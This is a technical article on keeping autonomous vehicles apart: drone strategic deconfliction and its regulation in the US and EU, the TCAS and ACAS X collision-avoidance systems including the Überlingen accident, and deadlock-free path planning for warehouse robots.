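The size of the box matters much more here than whether the conformance rate is 90% or 95%. An inaccurate drone in a wide box can have the same conformance rate as an accurate drone in a narrow one, but the wide box keeps other drones farther away. Egorov and colleagues conclude that a conformance rate alone isn't enough to meet a safety target, so a specification should also state the size of the boxes.

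Higher conformance also takes up more airspace. To stay inside for 95% of the flight, a drone needed a margin of 41 to 146 metres on each side, depending on its errors. For 99%, it needed 81 to 274 metres. The study left out wind and other weather, which would probably require even wider margins.

The second study, *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* by Evans, Egorov and colleagues, varied the amount of traffic and the share of operators that take part. One setting was a 25-kilometre square with random flights out and back. The other was a 5-kilometre square in Denver, where half the flights were deliveries from real warehouse locations and the rest included inspections along roads and railways. Traffic ranged from 100 to several hundred flights an hour.

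Collisions were too rare to count directly once the drones planned their flights, so the researchers estimated them. They counted how often two drones passed within 42.5 metres of each other and multiplied by 0.176, the share of such passes that ended in a collision without planning. This assumes that planning doesn't change how likely a close pass is to end in a collision, which the researchers could not check.

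Planning reduced collisions by about 99% in both settings, at every level of traffic, when everyone took part and conformance was 95%. Conflicts grow roughly with the square of the number of drones, so ten times as many drones would cancel out that reduction, though the study did not test such a large increase.

Raising conformance from 95% to 99% made little difference, though the researchers tested this only in the simple setting. Participation mattered far more. When only 75% of flights took part, the benefit fell by 25% in the simple setting and by 41% in Denver, so planning prevented about 74% and 58% of collisions, respectively, instead of 99%.

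The Denver result is close to a simple estimate. Planning separates two drones reliably only if both take part. If a share q of drones takes part and all drones mix at random, both drones take part in q² of encounters. For q = 0.75 this is 0.56, so the benefit should fall by 44%. The benefit fell by less in the simple setting, and Evans and colleagues suggest that traffic complexity may explain the difference. Designers without local data should use the more pessimistic figure.

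### Shared airspace around Dallas

The first commercial test of the procedure is in North Texas, where the FAA and NASA oversee an evaluation that the drone companies largely run themselves. According to Butterworth-Hayes's *One year on*, the delivery companies Manna and Wing, working with the service supplier ANRA, made the first operational flights with automatic coordination there on 25 June 2024. The FAA then issued letters of acceptance, which let companies use the service to coordinate overlapping flights beyond their operators' sight. Another delivery company, Flytrex, began sharing airspace with Wing in 2025.

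The programme had 17 service providers and operators in January 2026. That figure and the most detailed traffic data come from a Flytrex press release in sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). In January and February, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles (2.2 kilometres) from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The headline in June gives a total of nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, but the text has only "thousands".

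Flytrex also claims "zero airspace conflicts" but does not define the term. If it means that no two accepted plans overlapped, it shows that the software did what F3548-21 requires, but not that the drones stayed in their boxes. The release gives no data on how often drones strayed, how close they came to one another or how many flights had to wait. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) attributes the same figures to the companies and adds no independent data.

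Even 8,000 flights without a collision would be weak evidence of safety. If each delivery takes ten minutes, the rule of three implies only that the collision rate is probably below 2.3 per 1,000 flight hours. The traffic was also much thinner than in the simulations. 8,000 flights in 31 days is about 26 an hour across both sites, assuming ten hours of flying a day, whereas the Denver simulation started at 100 an hour in a single 5-kilometre square.

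Independent evidence is scarce. GAO visited the area and saw companies make deliveries, but its audit contains no figures for conflicts or deviations there. The FAA wrote in its 2025 proposal for new drone rules that the evaluation had shown industry can effectively govern many aspects of such a system itself. This judgement deserves some weight because the FAA had access to the operation, but it is not a measurement of collision risk.

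Butterworth-Hayes reports no major safety incidents in the first year, but describes failures in some companies' systems during qualification that affected the wider network and blocked new flights. Industry participants told him that these failures were very rare and quickly dealt with. Blocking take-off is the right response for a drone on the ground, but a drone in the air that needs a new plan during such a failure cannot get one, so it needs a fallback manoeuvre that does not depend on the network.

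### Whether planning ahead is enough

The industry disagrees about how much in-flight deconfliction drones need. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson disagreed in October 2026 about strategic and "dynamic" deconfliction. A year earlier, Wing's head of traffic management, Reinaldo Negron, had told Butterworth-Hayes that coordinating overlapping flights no longer limited operations in shared airspace.

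There are good reasons to rely mainly on planning. It works before the drone is in danger, so a slow data link causes a late departure rather than a collision. Changes in flight can also create new problems. If a drone leaves its boxes to dodge another, and its supplier can't find a new plan without conflicts, F3548-21 may require the supplier to declare the flight contingent. Its neighbours may then have to move too, so in dense traffic one evasive manoeuvre could disrupt many plans.

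The main counterargument is that plans go out of date. Commercial UAV News argues that low-altitude airspace also needs a layer for communication and coordination during flight, because missions change after take-off. Nobody can file a police drone's route an hour before an emergency, for example. According to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*, the company Skypuzzler says its "digital air traffic controller" could provide the tactical deconfliction that drones will need once traffic grows beyond today's low density. Skypuzzler has a product to sell, but the square law for conflicts supports its point about density.

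The risk budget for the delivery companies helps to settle the question. They expect one conflict per 100 flight hours, one near mid-air collision in 100 becomes a collision, and their target is 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour. If planning prevents 99% of collisions and no other layer exists, the rate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour,

which is ten times the target. A second layer that resolves nine out of ten of the remaining conflicts would close the gap. But if only 75% of flights take part and planning prevents 58% of collisions, as in Denver, the rate is 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The other layers would then have to resolve all but one in about 400 of the remaining conflicts, which is far more than current standards for detect-and-avoid equipment require.

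Planning can prevent most conflicts among drones that all take part in it, but those drones still need a second layer of conflict avoidance. To avoid a helicopter with no shared plan, drones must rely entirely on that second layer, whether it uses fixed rules or a learned policy.

### The problem with first come, first served

F3548-21 favours the plan that came first when two flights have equal priority and are not allowed to overlap. This rule is easy to check and doesn't require companies to reveal what their flights are worth. It also gives an operator some certainty, because only a flight with higher priority can displace an accepted plan.

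First-come, first-served reservation favours whoever can plan earliest. A company that maps a construction site knows its schedule a week ahead, while a restaurant's delivery company learns of an order minutes before take-off. Suppose the mapping company reserves an area one kilometre square for two hours. A delivery drone routed through the middle may have to fly up to a kilometre farther to get around it, which takes 50 seconds at 20 m/s. For 50 deliveries, that adds up to about 42 minutes of extra flight, which the mapping company does not pay for.

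First come, first served also gives operators a reason to reserve more airspace than they need. ASTM intends boxes to be as small as the safety target allows, but an operator can stay inside a wide box more easily, and it is other operators who lose the use of the extra airspace. In simulations by Egorov and colleagues, the least accurate drones needed a margin 3.5 times as wide as the most accurate ones for the same 95% conformance. Better navigation would let an operator reserve less airspace, but the operator has little reason to pay for it when the benefit goes to its competitors.

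A flight without a clear route keeps no place in a queue, like a car that an intersection manager refuses, so the procedure has no progress guarantee or fairness bound. ASTM acknowledges that this version of its standard sets no fairness requirements. The standard only requires suppliers to log information that could help with such requirements later.

A regulator could limit how early operators may file, or charge them for the airspace and time they reserve. The limit would hurt operators who need certainty, and the charge would favour rich companies. A regulator that wants to judge whether the system is fair should ask now, while traffic is light, for logs that show at least who waits and for how long.

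### The proposed American rules

The FAA's proposal of August 2025 would replace case-by-case waivers with general rules. Part 108 would cover the flights and their operators, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply traffic services. The FAA would certify these companies as "automated data service providers"; they now rely on individual letters of acceptance.

According to CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, the FAA is considering a requirement for strategic deconfliction between drones over populated areas. This would address the largest weakness in the simulations by raising participation, though not to 100%, because hobbyists and operators who keep their drones in sight would remain under other rules.

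The most disputed part is the right of way that drones would gain over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Drones would not gain it near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a pilot could keep the right of way by using ADS-B Out or a cheap portable beacon, for which the FAA plans to write requirements.

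The proposal makes sense because most drones rely on ADS-B, so they would have to yield mainly to aircraft they can detect. But if a glider has no beacon and the drone has no camera or radar, the drone and the glider's pilot may fail to detect each other. The rule would then determine who was at fault but would not prevent the collision.

Portable beacons would help, but they are not fully reliable. In government tests in 2024, the signal depended on where the beacon was in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. GAO notes that the signal losses from these factors can multiply. A pilot could therefore switch on a beacon and wrongly believe that drones can detect the aircraft. Drone operators should treat the beacons' range as an assumption that needs monitoring.

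The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask specifically about beacons and the right of way. It then missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. According to Ryan, the White House office that reviews regulations has had the text since 10 July, and the rule may still change on any of these points.

In February 2026, GAO criticized the FAA for lacking specific plans for what comes after this rule, including two-way communication between drones and crewed aircraft. One FAA timeline for drone detect-and-avoid runs until 2030 but has no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had concentrated on the new rule and on waivers. The Department of Transportation agreed with GAO's recommendation to fill this gap, including by estimating the costs.

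### U-space in Europe

In Europe, EU Implementing Regulation 2021/664 has been binding since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member state designates as "U-space". A drone operator there must use a certified service provider and obtain an authorisation for each flight. The provider checks for conflicts with other authorised flights and gives priority to special operations such as police and rescue flights. It handles other requests first come, first served, so Europe has the same fairness problem as Dallas. Each member state decides whether to require conformance monitoring.

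EU Implementing Regulation 2021/666 requires crewed aircraft in U-space to make their position continuously available to the service providers electronically where air traffic controllers are not in charge. In controlled airspace, controllers can temporarily change the boundaries of U-space to keep drones and crewed aircraft apart. The American proposal, by contrast, would let an aircraft without a beacon fly among drones but take away its right of way. The European rules protect better against a collision that neither side sees coming, but they restrict where aircraft without a beacon can fly.

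The European system is also harder to join. ANRA's chief executive, Amit Ganjoo, told Butterworth-Hayes that certification is more demanding than in the United States and that Europe will probably have fewer suppliers as a result. Unmanned Airspace reported in July 2026 that the European regulator EASA had proposed a new category, "U-space light". Lighter requirements could improve overall safety if they persuade more operators to take part, because in the simulations by Evans and colleagues, participation mattered much more than a few points of conformance.

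## Avoiding a collision in the last minute of flight

When planning and early changes of course have failed, an aircraft has less than a minute left to avoid a collision. For this situation, large airliners worldwide must carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which ICAO calls ACAS II. It lets two aircraft coordinate a manoeuvre by radio without a central manager, and the newest systems for drones were developed from it.

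### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS works through these steps, repeating the first two about once a second for a nearby aircraft:

1. Interrogation: TCAS sends a radio query, and the other aircraft's transponder replies with its altitude. The delay gives the distance.
2. Threat test: TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, and applies a similar test to altitude. If both results are low enough, it first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots, and then a resolution advisory, which tells them how to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the time thresholds are 48 and 35 seconds.
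3. Choice of direction: TCAS predicts how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It normally picks the direction with more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
4. Coordination: TCAS sends a message that rules out one direction for the other aircraft. If it has chosen to climb, the other aircraft may only descend. An aircraft that receives such a message before choosing takes the opposite direction.
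5. Tie-break: if both aircraft choose before either message arrives, they may pick the same direction. The aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice.

Suppose two airliners at 36,000 feet are closing at 900 knots. They reach the 35-second threshold when they are 8.75 nautical miles (16 km) apart. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot responds within five seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft about 710 feet before closest approach. The aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends, but they gain no separation if both climb.

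TCAS keeps monitoring the conflict after the first advisory. If the other aircraft's movements make the manoeuvre inadequate, TCAS can increase the advised climb or descent rate to 2,500 feet per minute, or switch the advisory from climb to descend or the reverse.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. They collided, and all 71 people on board died. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

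| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
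| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required separation but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS advice would probably have prevented it too, if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS.

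TCAS did not reverse its advice because the aircraft first had to be at least 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both were descending at nearly the same height, so they never met that condition. A later version, 7.1, detects this kind of vertical chase and can reverse the advice to one of the aircraft.

The controller could not see the contradiction. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alarm and main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. The Boeing crew's report overlapped with a call from a third aircraft on his other frequency.

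In a near miss over Japan in January 2001, a controller had also contradicted TCAS and a crew had manoeuvred against its advice. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the two events led to clearer rules. Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is an advisory that would endanger the aircraft; stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence. ICAO (2002) also cites a rule that, once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to their instructions.

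The controller's part of the rule depends on a report that may arrive late or not at all. In 2004, BFU recommended developing an automatic link to tell controllers about advisories. Aircraft transmit this information to ground stations, but EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) notes that controllers' screens typically do not show it.

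A drone traffic service that can send new routes during flight is also a second source of commands. Its specification should give avoidance manoeuvres priority over any new route and require the drone to report each manoeuvre automatically. The service should then stop sending that drone instructions until the manoeuvre ends, and keep other drones out of its way.

### How ACAS X calculates its advice

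Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand and found them very hard to change. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists noisy sensors and variable pilot behaviour among the main difficulties. ACAS X uses probabilities to handle both.

Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action. For vertical advice, the state consists of the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory already in force. The possible actions are the advisories, including none. The designers assign a high cost to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and much lower costs to alerts and reversals. The expected cost of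 action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

Here C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the next state will be s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The minimum is the cost of the best action a′ from s′. A computer starts at closest approach, when the state shows whether an NMAC has occurred, and works backwards one second at a time. It stores the results in a table before any aircraft uses them.

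Suppose an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If an aircraft climbs now, it has a 0.2% chance of an NMAC, so the expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012. If it waits a second, there is a 50% chance that the other aircraft will level off and remove the danger. Otherwise it has to climb after all, with a 0.4% chance of an NMAC. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.5 × 0.014 = 0.007, so the aircraft should wait. If the later climb had a 4% chance of an NMAC instead, the expected penalty for waiting would be 0.025, and the aircraft should climb now.

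The system calculates when to alert and when to reverse from the penalties and the model, so nobody has to write a rule such as "alert at 35 seconds". If a reversal has a penalty of 0.02, it is worth making only if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than two percentage points. People still have to choose the penalties, and a higher penalty for alerts means fewer false alarms but more collisions.

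In flight, ACAS X estimates which states the aircraft could be in and how likely each one is. For each advisory, it looks up the costs for those states and averages them, weighted by likelihood. It adds a large cost to advisories in any direction the other aircraft has ruled out, then picks the advisory with the lowest total.

*Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version of the newer ACAS X for airliners, in simulated encounters with an aircraft that had a transponder but no collision avoidance system. The encounters came from a statistical model of US radar data from 2007 and 2008, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) meant passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio was 0.030 for TCAS and 0.014 for ACAS Xa. ICAO reports a smaller improvement of about 20%, with fewer unnecessary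 alerts and reversals, and accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS.

### What a learned policy can borrow from it

ACAS X is the closest precedent for putting an optimised policy into a safety standard. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* calls the method machine learning, but the designers specified the model and the penalties, and a computer calculated the best actions from them.

The standard for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, sets a performance target and also includes the algorithms, written in the programming language Julia, and a test suite with the results that a manufacturer's equipment must reproduce. EUROCAE, the European body for avionics standards, lists it at 1,810 pages. The software must also meet DO-178C, the usual aviation software standard. A manufacturer may add certain optional functions, such as a different minimum altitude for advisories, but the test suite does not cover them,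 so the manufacturer must provide its own safety case for them.

A standards body could treat a neural network similarly by freezing its weights and publishing a set of inputs with the correct outputs. The network would then be repeatable, but it would lack two properties of a table. An engineer can recalculate a strange table entry from the model and costs, but can't do the same for a single weight in a network. ACAS X also calculates costs between table entries by averaging the neighbouring ones, so the result always lies between them, whereas a network can behave well at two tested points and badly between them. Researchers who have compressed the ACAS Xu tables into neural networks to save memory therefore need other ways to check the result.

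The precedent has limits too. A test suite shows that a manufacturer has copied the algorithm correctly, but not that the algorithm is safe. If real pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, every table entry could match the standard and the advice could still come too late. Tables also work only for small problems. A policy for 20 cars at a crossing would have far too many states to list, which is a major reason for using a network instead.

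### Drones that turn instead of climbing

TCAS advises only vertical manoeuvres, but many drones climb too slowly for these to work. ACAS Xu can therefore also advise a turn, although turning is often less efficient. *Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid* (Edwards and Mackay, 2018) reports that a vertical manoeuvre produces almost as much separation as the distance the aircraft moves, but a turn can produce very little when two paths cross, depending on the time left.

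A drone that turns can also interfere with an airliner that climbs or descends. Suppose TCAS instructs an airliner to descend past a drone that is climbing near its maximum altitude. The drone's own system commands a turn, but the drone can't turn and keep climbing at that height, so it descends too, much as both aircraft did at Überlingen.

Londner tested this problem in several million simulated encounters. As soon as the drone received advice to turn, it changed its vertical speed towards the crewed aircraft's intended path. In the harshest tests, it also ignored the advice to turn. For a crewed aircraft with TCAS, changes of up to 500 feet per minute did not raise the risk above the 0.030 baseline, but larger changes did. With ACAS Xa, the risk stayed below that baseline in every case.

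The remedy was one-way coordination, in which the crewed aircraft's choice restricts the drone but not the other way round. If the airliner climbs, the drone must not climb, regardless of any turn its own system advises. With this rule, the risk fell below the baseline for both TCAS and ACAS Xa, whatever the drone's vertical speed. The airliners need no new equipment, so this is a practical way to introduce a new system among thousands of old ones.

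The test deliberately made harsh assumptions about the drone's manoeuvres but assumed that its sensors were perfect. The encounter model also covers aircraft that receive air traffic services, so the results are of little use for judging what happens when a delivery drone meets a crop duster at 300 feet. They measure how well the crewed aircraft's system performs against a drone, and are not risk ratios for ACAS Xu itself.

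*RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) used a wider range of encounters, including some near airports and some without air traffic control. Its simulations supported the US standard for detect-and-avoid systems on drones, but it left encounters between a drone with ACAS Xu and an aircraft with TCAS for future work. A buyer should therefore ask for a risk ratio calculated with the drone's own speed and sensors, in the kind of traffic the drone will meet.

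### Where the drone standards stand

RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, published the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386 in December 2020. The standard covers flight away from airports, and by default ACAS Xu gives no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 147* (2024), Revision A will add functions for flight near airports. RTCA planned to publish the revision in June 2026, so a designer should check which edition applies.

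DO-396 is the standard for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones such as the two above the park. Committee minutes from October 2024 list the standard as completed and published (RTCA, 2025).

The FAA approves equipment through technical standard orders, which can use RTCA's standards as their basis, so publishing a standard does not by itself approve any equipment. The 2020 edition of DO-386 follows DO-365B, an edition of the general detect-and-avoid standard. An FAA status report (2026) already links DO-365D, a later edition in preparation, to the order for detect-and-avoid equipment. A manufacturer that builds to the 2020 text may therefore also have to show that its equipment meets newer requirements.

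### Where the last layer fails

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no resolution advisory if the transponder does not report altitude. ACAS Xu can also use radar on the drone to detect aircraft that transmit nothing, but these aircraft cannot coordinate with the drone, so it has to avoid them alone. If two delivery drones are not allowed to transmit ADS-B, they need another radio link to agree on which direction each will take.

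Avoidance systems also have less room to act near the ground. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, an RTCA team began studying whether to lower the altitude limits for ACAS Xa advisories. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, asked 12 pilots about reducing the limit from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. More advisories at low altitude could prevent collisions but could disrupt landings. The NTSB, which investigates US accidents, has separately asked RTCA to finish a standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version.

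Avoiding several aircraft is harder than avoiding one. TCAS looks for a single manoeuvre that works against all of them, but may not achieve its target separation from each. ACAS X uses tables solved for one other aircraft at a time. A table for two would be 27,000 times larger if each additional aircraft added three quantities to the state and each quantity had 30 possible values. During flight, the system combines the costs for each aircraft, so its advice may not be the best for the whole group. Published results for pairs of aircraft cannot show how the system will perform among many drones.

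A manoeuvre can also create a new conflict. At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended through the next flight level, where another aircraft could have been, and collided 1,110 feet below their assigned altitude. TCAS limits its target separation partly to keep aircraft away from traffic at neighbouring levels.

Sensor errors can have the same effect. Suppose a glider is about to pass 300 feet above a drone, but the drone's radar places it 50 feet below. The drone climbs 300 feet to avoid it and hits it. Edwards and Mackay call this induced risk and separate it from unresolved risk, the conflicts that the system fails to prevent. The risk ratio is the sum of the two. A ratio of 0.1 could mean that a system prevents 90% of NMACs and causes none, or that it prevents 95% and causes as many new ones as it leaves unresolved. In the second case, half of the remaining NMACs would not have happened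 without the system, so an assessor should ask for the two figures separately.

A larger safety margin guards against sensor errors but causes more alerts. In Edwards and Mackay's simplified model, which assumes normally distributed errors, the number of alerts for each conflict that would otherwise occur is the desired separation divided by the distance that counts as a conflict. If a drone aims for 500 feet of separation and a conflict means passing within 100 feet, it alerts five times for every conflict that would have occurred. At least four of the five resulting manoeuvres are unnecessary, and in dense traffic each one may take the drone into another aircraft's path.

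## Keeping warehouse robots moving without deadlock

Unlike an aircraft about to collide, a warehouse robot can usually just stop. This makes separation fairly easy to guarantee. It is harder to guarantee progress, meaning that every robot eventually reaches its destination. A planner may miss paths that would have worked, a delay may turn a good plan into a deadlock, or a robot may be left waiting because others keep going first.

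### Planning paths on a grid

Researchers call the planning problem multi-agent path finding. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) defines it on a network of places, such as the cells of a grid. Each robot has its own start and target, and at each time step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots conflict if they are in the same cell at the same time or swap cells in one step. A common goal is to minimise the sum of the robots' arrival times.

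Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a bay beside cell 4 with room for one robot. Robot A must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1.

Prioritised planning puts the robots in order and plans for one at a time. Each robot takes the shortest path that avoids the robots already planned. If A comes first, it drives straight through, and B moves into the bay to let it pass:

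| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 4 | bay | bay | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A arrives at time 4 and B at time 7, for a total of 11. If B comes first, the planner fails because B drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at time 2, long before A could get to the bay.

Conflict-based search doesn't need an order. It begins with each robot's shortest path and ignores the other robot. When it finds a conflict, it creates two alternatives, each of which forbids one of the robots to make the conflicting move, and plans a new path for that robot. In the corridor, one series of alternatives leaves A's path alone and changes only B's:

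| New restriction on B | B's path from time 0 | Total | Conflict with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8 | Both in cell 3 at time 2 |
| Not in cell 3 at time 2 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | Swap cells 3 and 4 after time 2 |
| No move from 4 to 3 after time 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | Both in cell 4 at time 3 |
| Not in cell 4 at time 3 | 5, 4, bay, bay, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 11 | None |

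The search always continues from the alternative with the lowest total, so it also tries paths on which A gives way. It stops at a total of 11 because every pair of paths with a lower total has a conflict.

### Why prioritised planning can miss a solution

If the bay is moved from cell 4 to cell 3, prioritised planning fails whichever robot has priority. That robot never waits for the other, so it drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at time 2, but the other robot needs three steps to get into the bay. Conflict-based search finds a solution in which A waits one step before setting off, which gives B time to reach the bay. The total is again 11.

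*Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives a similar example and explains that prioritised planning is fast because it leaves such plans out. The paper also notes that the planner usually does not change a path once it has fixed it.

A warehouse designer can avoid the problem with a layout where every robot can wait indefinitely at its start and its target without blocking another robot. Ma and colleagues prove that prioritised planning then works in any order. In the worst case, each robot waits at its start until all those ahead of it in the order have arrived. The corridor does not meet this condition because both robots start in the only lane. Ma and colleagues also developed a search that decides the order of two robots only when their paths collide. On layouts that meet the condition, it planned paths for 600 robots in less than a minute.

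Conflict-based search guarantees the lowest total travel time, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of robots. *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) reports that optimal planners can handle a few hundred robots, and planners that accept longer paths can handle thousands.

The grid also doesn't account for the robots' size. When B moves from the bay into cell 4, A is still leaving that cell at a right angle to B's path. If the robots are round and wider than about 71% of a cell, they touch during this step, even though the plan contains no conflict. An assessor should therefore check the cell size before accepting a grid plan as evidence of separation. The grid also makes journeys longer. Combrink and colleagues found that planning in continuous time, with diagonal and other slanting moves, reduced total travel time by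 at least 5% on average on narrow maps and 17% on open ones.

### Preventing deadlock

One-way aisles prevent head-on meetings, but robots can still deadlock in a ring. Suppose four one-way aisles surround a block of shelves, and each has room for two robots. If all eight places are full and the robot at the front of each aisle needs to continue round the block, none of them can move, even if the rest of the warehouse is empty.

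Ordered reservation prevents deadlocks in which robots wait for each other in a ring. The designer numbers the cells, and every robot must reserve the cells it needs in ascending order. A waiting robot is therefore always waiting for a cell with a higher number than any it holds. A ring cannot form, because the numbers would have to rise from each robot to the next and still return to the starting number. The drawback is that a robot going from cell 8 to cell 1 must reserve cell 1 first, so cell 1 stays empty until the robot arrives. For a narrow aisle, the simplest version is to reserve the whole aisle before entering it.

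A planner can also choose paths that cannot form a ring, whatever the robots' timing. *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2021) does this with a form of prioritised planning, avoiding any move that could complete a ring with the paths already planned. Like ordinary prioritised planning, it can fail to find a solution if it plans the robots in a bad order.

A less restrictive method is to check each move just before it happens. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRing*, place such a check, which they call a guard, between the planner and the robots. For a robot that wants to enter the next aisle, the guard works as follows:

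1. If the next aisle is full, the robot waits.
2. If the aisle would still have a free place after the robot entered, the robot may go.
3. If the robot would take the last place, the guard finds out where the robot at the front of that aisle wants to go next. If that aisle is also full, it looks at the robot at the front there, and so on.
4. If this chain reaches an exit, an aisle with room or the aisle the robot is about to leave, the robot may go. If the chain leads back to the aisle the robot wants to enter, the robot waits.

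Suppose seven of the eight places around the block are full. The guard prevents a robot in a side aisle from taking the last one. A robot already on the ring may take it, because it frees the place it leaves, so the ring keeps turning. The guard also checks route changes, since a robot at the front of a full aisle could close a ring by changing its route, without moving.

Lin and colleagues prove that no ring of full aisles ever forms, even if the planner gives bad instructions or stops working. The proof assumes that every aisle has room for at least two robots. With room for only one, checking a single step ahead is not enough, and deciding whether a state is safe is NP-hard in general.

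The guarantee limits traffic. If three robots are between the stop lines at the two ends of a two-place aisle and the front one stops, the last has to stop in the crossing behind. A rule that always keeps crossings clear can therefore let only two robots into the aisle at a time. With B places and a travel time of T between the stop lines, the flow is at most

λ = B/T.

With two places, a distance of 12 metres and a speed of 1.5 m/s, T is 8 seconds and the limit is 15 robots a minute. No planner can exceed this limit without losing the guarantee or sending robots another way.

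### Absorbing delays

Robots often run late, for example when they stop for a person or a worker takes longer to pick an item. Suppose robot A stalls in cell 2 of the corridor with the bay beside cell 4. If B follows the timetable, it leaves the bay at time 4 and meets A head-on, and neither can move.

The usual remedy is to keep the planned order of passage and ignore the planned times. A may enter cell 4 only after B has left it for the bay, and B may return only after A has left for cell 5. If A is 20 seconds late, B waits in the bay 20 seconds longer. The robots behind B may also be late, but the plan still works.

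However, a strict order can cause a deadlock if the planner changes it along the way. Suppose robot A has to pass crossing X and then crossing Y, while robot B has to pass Y and then X. If the order puts B first at X and A first at Y, A waits at X for B and B waits at Y for A. Neither can move even if every aisle is empty, so a guard that checks only for full aisles can't detect the deadlock.

Lin and colleagues therefore let the planned order expire. If a crossing has admitted no robots for 10 seconds, it admits the first one that the guard allows. They tested three planners in simulation on eight floor layouts. No runs ended in deadlock with the guard and the expiry, compared with 80 of 126 with a strict order and no guard.

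Safety did not reduce throughput in Lin and colleagues' main comparison, which used two smaller grids. The full method delivered 49 robots a minute, compared with 46 for a conventional planner that replans every few seconds. Under heavy disturbance, the figures were 41 and 34. The guard alone, with fixed routes and no planner, delivered 43, or 33 under heavy disturbance. A good planner therefore improves throughput, but the robots can keep moving without one. Lin and colleagues programmed the rival methods themselves, so the differences in throughput are less certain than the proof.

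The proof guarantees less progress than a good specification would require. While new robots keep arriving, it ensures only that some robot moves within a fixed time after disturbances end, so others could keep overtaking the same robot. All robots are certain to get out only if no more enter. In the 114 runs where the researchers tracked every robot, none was stuck at the end, but a specification should still add a fairness bound.

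### Detecting deadlock and undoing it

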